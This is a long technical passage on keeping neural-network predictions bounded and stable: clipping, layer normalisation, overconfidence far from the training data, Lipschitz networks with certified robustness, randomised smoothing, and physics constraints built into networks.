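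The designer can also divide the range into bins, say ten of 10 mm each, and have the network give each bin a probability. The prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities, so it always lies between 5 and 95 mm. The gradients stay large when the network is wrong, because cross-entropy works here too. But the network cannot predict 99.3 mm. Training also pushes the probabilities of the bins above 70 mm towards zero, because Kumar's soil sank only 63 mm during the training period and no training example falls in those bins.

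Far from the training data, a ReLU network's raw outputs still follow straight lines. Clipping or a sigmoid head therefore usually sends predictions there to one of the limits, and a network with bins usually puts nearly all the probability in one bin.

### Layer normalisation

Normalisation inside the network makes predictions for distant inputs level off, usually before they reach an extreme. For each input, layer normalisation takes the values of all the units in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then usually multiplies each value by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) also adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, to the variance to prevent division by zero.

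If a layer has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The normalised values would be the same if the original values were a thousand times larger. Their squares add up to 4, the number of units. In general, if we ignore the tiny constant and the learned scale and shift, d normalised values form a vector of length √d, as *BAL* (2026) notes. If the next layer is the output layer, with weights w, the output can't exceed √d times the length of w, plus the bias.

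Far from the origin, the values entering the normalisation grow in proportion to the distance t, and so does their standard deviation. Dividing the values by their standard deviation therefore gives results that approach constants. As a result, the network's output levels off along each ray, at a value that can depend on the ray's direction. Any connection that carries the original signal to the output without normalising it removes this protection.

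If the values in the layer are widely spread, the division also shrinks the gradients that reach earlier layers by the same factor, and if the values are nearly equal, it makes those gradients larger.

### What one such layer guarantees

The bound depends on the weights, which could be huge. Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single limit on the output holds for all networks with layer normalisation that fit the training data equally well. A useful guarantee therefore has to be based on which weights training produces.

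Ziomek and colleagues study the same idealisation as Xu and colleagues, an infinitely wide network. They assume that gradient descent minimises the squared error until it converges. The prediction for an input x, averaged over random starting weights, is then

f(x) = a₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + aₙΘ(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs. The function Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another. The coefficients aᵢ depend on the training data and the architecture but not on x.

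Without layer normalisation, Θ can grow without limit as x moves away from the training data, and for some training sets the prediction does too. Adding at least one normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps Θ(x, x) at or below some constant C. Since Θ(x, x′)² is at most Θ(x, x)·Θ(x′, x′), the i-th term in the sum has size at most C|aᵢ|. The prediction therefore stays within ±C(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) for every input.

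The theorem assumes fully connected layers and normalisation without a learned scale or shift. Multiplying the activation's input by a positive number λ must multiply its output by a fixed power of λ greater than one half, as with ReLU. The training inputs must be distinct enough for the equations that determine the aᵢ to have a unique solution. One extension covers GELU, and another covers many other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation.

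Ziomek and colleagues call the result a certificate of safety, which seems too strong a term for their robot arm. The theorem bounds an average over infinitely wide networks, and that bound could be far above the highest safe voltage. Clipping the output at that voltage guarantees that no network can exceed it.

Their experiments do show that ordinary networks behave as the theorem predicts. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. Outside the training range, the predictions continued in straight lines without layer normalisation and soon levelled off with it. Which layer had the normalisation made little difference.

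They also predicted a measure of structural deviation in proteins from nine physical and chemical features. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the hardest test used larger ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation the model explains.

| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before both hidden layers | 0.60 | 0.50 |
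| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without layer normalisation made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins, which fits the theory. But XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because it adds up decision trees that each return one of a fixed set of values, and it did worst. Boundedness alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

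In another test, networks estimated people's ages from photographs. The training images showed people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test images showed people from other groups. R² on the test images was 0.47 with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before both. Normalising only before the second layer gave worse results, but the results were still clearly better than with no normalisation. This test is weaker evidence for the theory, because the new faces may not be far from the training data in the sense the theorem requires.

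### Certainty far from all data

Classifiers already have bounded outputs, since a probability lies between 0 and 1, but they can still become certain about inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose that two classes have logits 2t and t at distance t along a ray. The confidence in the first class is

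e^(2t)/(e^(2t) + e^t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

which is 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther away in almost every direction. The theorem requires only that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region where the network is linear. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common treatment for overconfidence, only delays the effect. With a constant of 10, the confidence in the example reaches 99.3% at t = 50 instead of t = 5. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range.

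Layer normalisation stops the logits from growing, but a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 99.995% confidence. A classifier will have low confidence far from the data only if its logits are close together there.

Each unit in a radial basis function network responds most strongly at one training point, and its response falls off as e^(−γr²) with the distance r from that point. Far from every training point, all the logits approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate a distance beyond which the probabilities stay close to 1/K. For example, with ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability is between 9% and 11% when the nearest training point is more than 2.2 away.

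Another approach replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution and averages the resulting predictions. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that this limits the confidence of a two-class network far from the data, but the limit may still be high. If the logit has mean 2t and standard deviation t, then as t grows, the average probability approaches the chance that the logit is positive, which is about 98%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) makes the same criticism and proposes a correction.

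*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) pairs a classifier with a second network that estimates the probability q that an input belongs with the training data. With K classes, each class's final probability is q times the classifier's own probability, plus (1 − q)/K. The second network's last layer multiplies ReLU values, which are never negative, by weights that are all negative. As these values grow with distance from the training data, q falls toward zero and every class's probability tends to 1/K. The theorem requires at least one of these values to grow, which was true in every case the researchers checked.

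Adding the second network barely reduced accuracy, but it did not help with ordinary unfamiliar images. On a task with nine groups of animals, a plain classifier's confidence separated animals from flowers with an AUC of 0.923. Training the classifier to be unsure about unrelated images raised the AUC to 0.969, and adding the second network did not change it. Meinke and colleagues note that an earlier design with a similar guarantee had an advantage over such training only on inputs very far from the data, such as random noise. A guarantee about the limit at infinity has little bearing on the inputs a classifier is likely to receive. Their second network does add a separate guarantee for slightly altered versions of unfamiliar images.

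### Uncertainty that grows with distance

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to also work at moderate distances. According to *probly* (2026), SNGP limits how much the network's layers can stretch distances, so that inputs far apart should remain far apart in the last hidden layer. Its output layer is a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

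Recent tests gave mixed results. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found that SNGP's uncertainty grew with distance from three clusters of points in a plane, but so did the uncertainty from two methods applied to an ordinary trained network. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that SNGP detected unfamiliar biomedical images substantially better than an ordinary network or repeated predictions with dropout. However, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that two related designs, DUQ and DDU, did worse than plain softmax confidence on recordings of brain signals. DUQ measures an input's distance to a centre for each class, and DDU estimates how densely the training examples fill the region around the input.

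Part of the difficulty is that SNGP measures distance in a space that the network learns. In *Draining Fictitious Knots*, Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2026) instead study a network whose error estimate depends on distance in the original inputs. Because this network treats each input coordinate separately, the distance-based part of the estimate can be zero where there are no data. If the reference points from the training data are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), it is zero at those points but also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0). With five reference points and ten coordinates, there can be 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, points where it is zero. Uncertainty rose in the direction away from the nearest real point at about 85% of test locations, and at 98–99% after a correction based on the distance to that point.

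Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to where the model is wrong. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods, including SNGP and DDU, on photographs each labelled by about fifty people. The labels let them estimate how much of the error on each image a perfect model could have avoided. They ranked the methods on identifying this avoidable error, and again on detecting unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. On a face-age task, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

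### Value estimates that feed on themselves

A bound is especially useful when a network's predictions become its own training targets. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many methods train a network to estimate the value Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number slightly below 1. The training target is the immediate reward plus γ times the network's estimate of the next action's value.

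When the training data are logs of past behaviour, the program may select a next action that nobody tried in that situation, so the network has to extrapolate that action's value. Suppose all rewards are zero, which makes the correct values zero too, but the first estimates are slightly positive and the network always rates the untried action 10% above the logged one. With γ = 0.99, each round of updates multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. After 50 rounds they are 71 times their initial size and still growing.

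In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), Ball, Smith and colleagues encountered this runaway growth when they trained on equal amounts of logged data and new experience. Adding layer normalisation to the value network stopped it. The program could still try unfamiliar actions, whereas methods that keep it close to the logged behaviour discourage this. Their complete method performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier ones, but it also used large groups of value networks and a different way of sampling the data, so layer normalisation accounts for only part of the improvement. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) also uses layer normalisation to limit the values of untried actions.

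Ball and colleagues give the length of the last layer's weight vector as the bound on Q. This is correct if the normalised values form a vector of length at most 1. With standard layer normalisation the length is √d, so for 256 units the bound is 16 times larger. Training can also raise the bound by increasing the weights. Layer normalisation therefore stops an untried action's value from growing without limit as the action becomes more unusual, but the value can still be too high.

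Sometimes the designer can calculate a tighter limit. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and clipping or a sigmoid head can keep the network's estimates within that limit. Similar reasoning applies to bounding the reward scores used to train language models.

### When the limit is wrong

A bounded prediction can be badly wrong, as when Kumar's tanh network levelled off at about 60 mm. In the straight-line experiment by Ziomek and colleagues, the ordinary ReLU network continued the line correctly, and layer normalisation made the extrapolation worse. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that some problems call for continuing a trend, and do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

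A limit also needs a better justification than the largest value seen so far. Clipping at 100 mm worked in the settlement example because the engineer knew how far the soil could sink. If the engineer had instead set the limit 20% above the largest training value of 63 mm, no prediction could have exceeded 76 mm, and the error in year ten would have been at least 23 mm. The same problem arises with floods larger than any on record, because the LSTM networks that hydrologists use have a built-in ceiling on the river flow they can predict.

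Bounds can also make mistakes harder to notice. A prediction of 290 mm would probably make an engineer suspicious, while 60 mm looks believable. Clipping after training has an advantage because the software can keep the raw output and warn the engineer whenever it falls outside the limits.

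## The case for limiting how fast an output can change

A bounded output can still swing from one end of its range to the other when the input barely changes. Attackers exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical case, in which an ordinary image classifier scored its top class 10.2 above the runner-up but changed its answer when the image moved a distance of only about 0.07. On this scale, turning one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness is a distance of 1.

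Testing can reveal such weaknesses but can't show that none remain, because a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Advocates of Lipschitz networks therefore argue that the design should guarantee stability, so that anyone can prove it from the weights.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

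for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. If L = 1, the output never moves farther than the input did.

The bias b in a layer's sum Wx + b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so only the weight matrix W can stretch the difference between two inputs. The most W can stretch any difference is by a factor equal to its largest singular value, called the spectral norm. ReLU and tanh never increase a difference, so L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. For example, if one layer stretches differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

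This product is easy to compute but often far larger than the true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return any positive inputs unchanged, and the true constant is 1.

The gap grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained ReLU networks on a function of two inputs, where a fine grid search can find nearly the steepest slope:

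| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

A more careful bound brought the last product down to 2,463, which is still over a hundred times too high. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

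### From the constant to a certificate

A classifier chooses the class with the highest logit. Let M be the margin between the highest logit and the runner-up, and suppose the logit vector has Lipschitz constant L. If an attacker moves the input by a distance δ, the logit vector moves by at most Lδ.

To change the answer, the attacker has to close the gap. The most efficient way is to lower the top logit by some amount a and raise a rival by the same amount. This closes the gap by 2a and moves the vector by √(a² + a²) = √2·a. A movement of Lδ can therefore close the gap by at most √2·Lδ, and the answer cannot change as long as

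δ < M/(√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certificate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used it in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to train more stable classifiers. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes no more work than an ordinary prediction, because the margin comes from the logits.

With a margin M of 0.5 and L = 1, the certificate is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. This is about two and a half times a common test radius of 36/255, or 0.141, so the prediction passes. A margin of 0.2 would be just enough. If L were the ten-layer bound of 19,248, a margin of 0.5 would give a certificate of only 0.00002. Multiplying all the logits by ten would not change the certificate, because both M and L would also grow tenfold.

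The test radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, is small. Each 32 × 32 image in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each. Brightening the whole image by one level moves it by √3072/255 = 0.217. A certificate of 36/255 does not cover that change, but one of 0.354 does.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at least as large as the test radius.

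### Layers that preserve length

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which makes the product of the spectral norms equal to 1. The other singular values may then be well below 1. If a layer halves differences in one direction, ten such layers can shrink them by a factor of 1,024. The network stays within the limit, but its logits barely respond to the input, so its margins and certificates are tiny.

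An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values equal 1. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) explains that a square orthogonal layer preserves the length of every signal in the forward pass and of every gradient in the backward pass.

The activation function can still shorten the gradient, because a ReLU unit whose total input is negative passes back no gradient. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations, like ReLU and tanh, act on one value at a time and never decrease. They prove that such a network is linear if the gradient of its single output has length 1 almost everywhere, so a nonlinear one must have a gradient shorter than 1 over part of its input space.

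The absolute value function shows how much slope a network can lose when each layer's spectral norm is limited to 1. The formula |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses the weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each has a spectral norm of √2, and dividing both by √2 to meet the limit leaves |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

Anil and colleagues' MaxMin activation sorts values in pairs, larger first, instead of setting some of them to zero. If the first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the output weights (1/√2, −1/√2) give exactly |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the vector's length. GroupSort does the same with larger groups.

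Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with L = 1. Their proof measures distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, and Brau and colleagues point out that it does not immediately carry over to the straight-line distance used in the certificate. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) showed that ReLU is less limited than it looked by proving a similar result for ReLU networks with residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output.

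### A decade of designs

Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, add a training penalty for weight matrices that are not orthogonal. The penalty is a soft constraint, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Most later designs train an unconstrained matrix and pass it through a formula whose result always meets the limit. This is harder to do for convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights all over an image. The Cayley and SOC designs of 2021 produce orthogonal convolutions. AOL (2022) takes less computation, but its convolutions are only nearly orthogonal. BRONet (2025) produces orthogonal convolutions with less computation than the 2021 designs.

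In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) changed the training step instead, so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping the sign, so they replaced convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and mixed the channels with orthogonal matrices.

A network with L = 1 still needs large margins, so designers use training losses that keep increasing the margin until the correct logit exceeds every other by at least √2 times the target radius.

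The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Design | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRONet's layers, with generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

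The models in the last two rows were trained with additional images generated by a diffusion model, which improved certified accuracy more than the change in design did. Model size also affects certified accuracy, and the LipNeXt in the fourth row has 256 million parameters while BRONet has 68 million. A LipNeXt of about BRONet's size reached 71.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, only 0.6 points more than BRONet.

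On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated images, had reached 52.3% and 40.7%. A LipNeXt trained for the much larger radius of 1 reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design, but had only 41.0% clean accuracy.

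### What the certificate costs

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best ordinary classifiers at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The best LipNeXt results are about 7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 34 points lower on ImageNet, or 50 points lower for the ImageNet model trained for radius 1. Part of this gap comes from the record-holders' better architectures rather than from the limit. But the median entry on the ImageNet leaderboard that Bunzel used scores 82.6%, still more than 25 points above the best LipNeXt result.

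*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that this loss is not inevitable, because an ideally robust function exists. Suppose there are two classes, with images of different classes always more than 2ε apart, and score each image by half the difference between its distances to the two classes. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is more than ε for every image in one class and less than −ε for every image in the other, so every correct answer has a certificate of at least ε. Calculating the score would require knowing every possible image of each class, so the argument shows only that an accurate, certified classifier is possible, not that training can find one.

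Results so far suggest that larger networks will help. When LipNeXt's layers were made four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, and its clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Gains from extra data may be harder to sustain. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

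Transformers are a more basic obstacle because the input to an attention layer determines both the values and the weights that mix them, so the slope of the output can grow without limit as the input grows. Layer normalisation doesn't solve this, because dividing by a standard deviation close to zero magnifies tiny differences. Some designs replace attention and layer normalisation with Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

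### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training is the most common alternative. Each training step finds a small change to an image that makes the network perform badly on it, then trains the network on the altered image. The architecture can stay the same, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls less. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture.

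Adversarial training also appears to produce better robustness. Twenty adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 76.4% accuracy under a standard set of attacks that could move the image by 0.5. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy is 55.8% at a smaller distance of 108/255, or about 0.42. But accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, because a network may be stable well beyond its certificate. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the gap reflects a difference in robustness.

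Input discretisation, a structural defence proposed in 2018, had no certificate either and failed under stronger evaluation. Brau and colleagues say this usually happens to defences tested only against known attacks.

Randomised smoothing does provide certificates. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes. If Φ is the normal distribution function from the first section, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever network is voting. In other words, averaging over noise imposes a Lipschitz limit of its own. The winner keeps its majority until p falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) = 0, so the certificate is

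σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier noise-adapting methods. Its predictions took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

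Smoothing works with any network, including transformers, and is well ahead on ImageNet. The smoothing-based method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) had 72.3% clean accuracy and certified 32.7% of images at radius 1.5, while the best earlier method in its comparison certified 30.6%. LipNeXt certified only 22.4%, even at the smaller radius of 1.

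Hu and colleagues reply that smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands of network runs to certify each image, so most studies certify no more than 1,000 images. Because smoothing estimates the vote from a sample, there is also a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is false. The case for Lipschitz networks therefore rests mainly on their fast, deterministic certificates, and much less on how many ImageNet photographs they can certify.

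### Proofs and rounding errors

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates on three ordinarily trained image classifiers. At the standard radii, the search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

Murray then tampered with the weights by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but leaves large rounding errors in the logits. The altered classifier for handwritten digits still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%. Murray's own certifier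 also bounds the rounding error, and it rejected every certificate that the search had disproved. The danger is therefore greatest when the user has no reason to trust whoever supplied the weights.

Ordinary software can also overstate certificates. The usual method of computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certificate that is too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

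### What the limit implies for extrapolation

A Lipschitz limit also applies far from the training data, but there it permits a wide range of predictions. If a network with a single output has Lipschitz constant L and predicts y₀ at a known point, its prediction at distance d from that point must lie between y₀ − Ld and y₀ + Ld. This range widens in proportion to d, and the limit gives no information about which value inside it is right.

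In the settlement example, the soil sinks at 50 mm a year at first, so a network needs L of about 50 to follow the whole curve. After two years the soil has sunk 63 mm. Eight years later, the band extends 8 × 50 = 400 mm either side of that value, from −337 to 463 mm. It contains the correct 99.3 mm, but also the ReLU network's 290 mm and the tanh network's 60 mm. Earlier readings don't narrow the band, because their bands all contain the band from the last reading.

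Ruling out 290 mm would require lowering L to about 28 mm a year. The network then could not fit the training data, since the soil sinks 39 mm in the first year. Other knowledge can narrow the band. For example, a monotone network could never predict that the soil rises again, which would remove the part of the band below 63 mm.

For images, the band of possible outputs is usually too wide to be useful. Two CIFAR-10 images whose colour values all differ by a quarter of the full range are 0.25 × √3072 = 13.9 apart. With L = 1, any logit could differ by up to 13.9 between them, but a margin of 0.2 is enough to certify a radius of 36/255. A certificate for one photograph therefore implies almost nothing about a new photograph of the same object.

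The limit is more useful when a system repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input. If L is below 1, each round shrinks the difference between any two starting values, so the process settles on a single value. With L = 0.9, a difference of 100 falls to about 0.5 after 50 rounds. Brau and colleagues describe audio-circuit simulations that use Lipschitz networks for this reason. A small L is also easier to justify when the network only corrects a known model, as in some flight controllers, because the model already accounts for most of the change.

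## The case for building known constraints into the network

In the settlement example, a Lipschitz limit allowed any prediction between −337 and 463 mm for year ten, and knowing that the soil never rises again increased the lower bound to 63 mm, the settlement at the end of year two. An engineer would also know that the soil sinks more slowly over time. It was sinking at 18.4 mm a year at the end of year two, so by year ten it can have sunk at most 63 + 8 × 18.4 = 210 mm. These two facts rule out both the ReLU network's 290 mm and the tanh network's 60 mm, though they still allow a wide range around the correct 99.3 mm.

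The case for hard constraints is that the rules they enforce hold for every input, so a network should obey them even on inputs far from its training data. Some common components already enforce such rules. A softmax always returns probabilities that add up to 1, and a convolution is equivariant to shifts, meaning that its output shifts when the image does.

### Penalties

The most common way to combine networks with physics is a penalty. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes times and positions as inputs and predicts the solution of a differential equation. The settlement curve s(t), for instance, satisfies ds/dt = 0.5(100 − s) and starts at zero. A PINN for it would minimise

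(error on the readings) + λ₁·(average of (ds/dt − 0.5(100 − s))² at chosen times) + λ₂·s(0)²,

where the designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The chosen times can run past the last reading, so the equation can guide the network out to year ten. But training enforces each term only on average, as *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) points out. According to *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025), the terms can also pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training, and small violations can build up over a long simulation.

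A penalty can also leave a constraint violated, because training balances the penalty against the fit to the data. Suppose two generators must together supply exactly 10 megawatts, but faulty measurements put them at 7 and 5. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the squared violation gives 6.33 and 4.33 for λ = 1, which add up to 10.67. With λ = 100 the total is 10.01, and no finite λ makes it exactly 10.

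Beucler and colleagues measured this trade-off in their 2020 work on convection. Their network, when trained without a penalty, violated the conservation laws more than linear regression did, and when trained on the penalty alone, it was less accurate than linear regression. They avoided the trade-off by letting the network predict most of the outputs and calculating the rest from the conservation equations. This version conserved energy and mass to within rounding error and was about as accurate as the unconstrained network.

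Other comparisons also favour exact constraints, with some caveats. *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints* (2026) reports clearly larger errors when penalties replaced exact boundary values, but warns that nobody had tuned the penalised runs for best performance. In *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026), a penalty on the air's velocity at a wing's surface led to unstable training and inaccurate predictions. What that paper calls a hard constraint cut the velocity there by up to a factor of 100, but did not guarantee that it would be zero.

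Some constraints are easy to enforce exactly. If a network outputs N(t) and the predicted settlement is t·N(t), the prediction at t = 0 is zero whatever the weights. Differential equations are much more difficult to build in. The review *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025) recommends trying hard constraints first and using penalties where strict compliance is unnecessary, or where hard constraints are cumbersome or slow training too much.

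### Restricting the signs of the weights

If every weight in a network is zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any unit in the first layer or any later layer, including the output. Such a network is called monotone. To keep the weights from becoming negative, training can adjust unrestricted numbers and use their squares as the weights. If the output should fall as some input rises, the designer reverses that input's sign. An input whose effect has no known direction can enter the first layer through weights of either sign.

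This guarantee can make the network much less flexible. ReLU is convex, which for a function of one input means its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with positive weights gives another convex function, and applying ReLU to it keeps it convex. A ReLU network with only positive weights therefore cannot level off, and it could not fit the settlement curve even inside the training range. Tanh units can fit it, but their output still reaches a plateau somewhere beyond the data.

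Input-convex networks make deliberate use of the same effect. Each layer computes

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + Vₖx + bₖ),

where σ is convex and never decreases, Wₖ has no negative entries, and Vₖ can have entries of either sign. The term Vₖx + bₖ is linear, so adding it does not affect convexity. The earlier formula |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a small example.

Engineers use such networks to model how rubber or living tissue responds to stretching. The network predicts the energy stored in the deformed material, and the derivative of the energy gives the stress. Deforming the material and returning it to its original shape then takes no net work, as it should for a perfectly elastic material. For the material to be stable, engineers usually require the energy to be polyconvex, which means that it is jointly convex in the deformation matrix, its cofactors and its determinant. These describe changes in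 length, area and volume. The usual inputs to the network are convex in these quantities, so a network that is convex and never decreasing in its inputs gives a polyconvex energy.

The benefits of built-in constraints depend on correct code. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models write material models that were supposed to satisfy nine physical conditions by construction, then tested each material model at many sampled deformations. Of the material models written by Claude Opus 4.7, 90% passed every check, and 95% did when a second agent had first inspected the code. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 47% and 60%. Passing does not prove that a material model always satisfies the conditions, because the checks cover only the sampled deformations.

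### Building a curve from its slope

Suau, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Networks*, start from the derivative instead of the weights. Let g be an ordinary network and σ the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. Then

U(x) = b₀ + ∫₀ˣ σ(b₁ + g(t)) dt

always increases, because its slope at x is σ(b₁ + g(x)). The weights of g can have any sign. To make the curve flatten as well, the designer nests a second integral:

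U(x) = b₀ + ∫₀ˣ σ(b₁ − ∫₀ᵗ σ(g(s)) ds) dt.

The inner integral grows with t, so the slope keeps falling but stays positive. This is the shape of the settlement curve.

For several inputs, a Shape-Preserving Network (SPN) sums one such function for each input and one function for each pair of inputs, with a correction wherever a pair's function would break a required shape. It cannot represent effects that depend on three inputs together. In practice, the network replaces the integrals with running sums over a grid of 50 to 100 points per input. The guarantee holds only within the grid's range, so for the settlement problem the designer would have to extend the grid to year ten before training.

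Suau and colleagues trained SPNs and ordinary ReLU networks on 1,000 noisy samples from the middle of each input's range and tested them on the rest. Within the training range, both kinds had mean squared errors of about 2 to 3 (in thousandths), roughly what the noise alone would produce. Outside it, the errors were:

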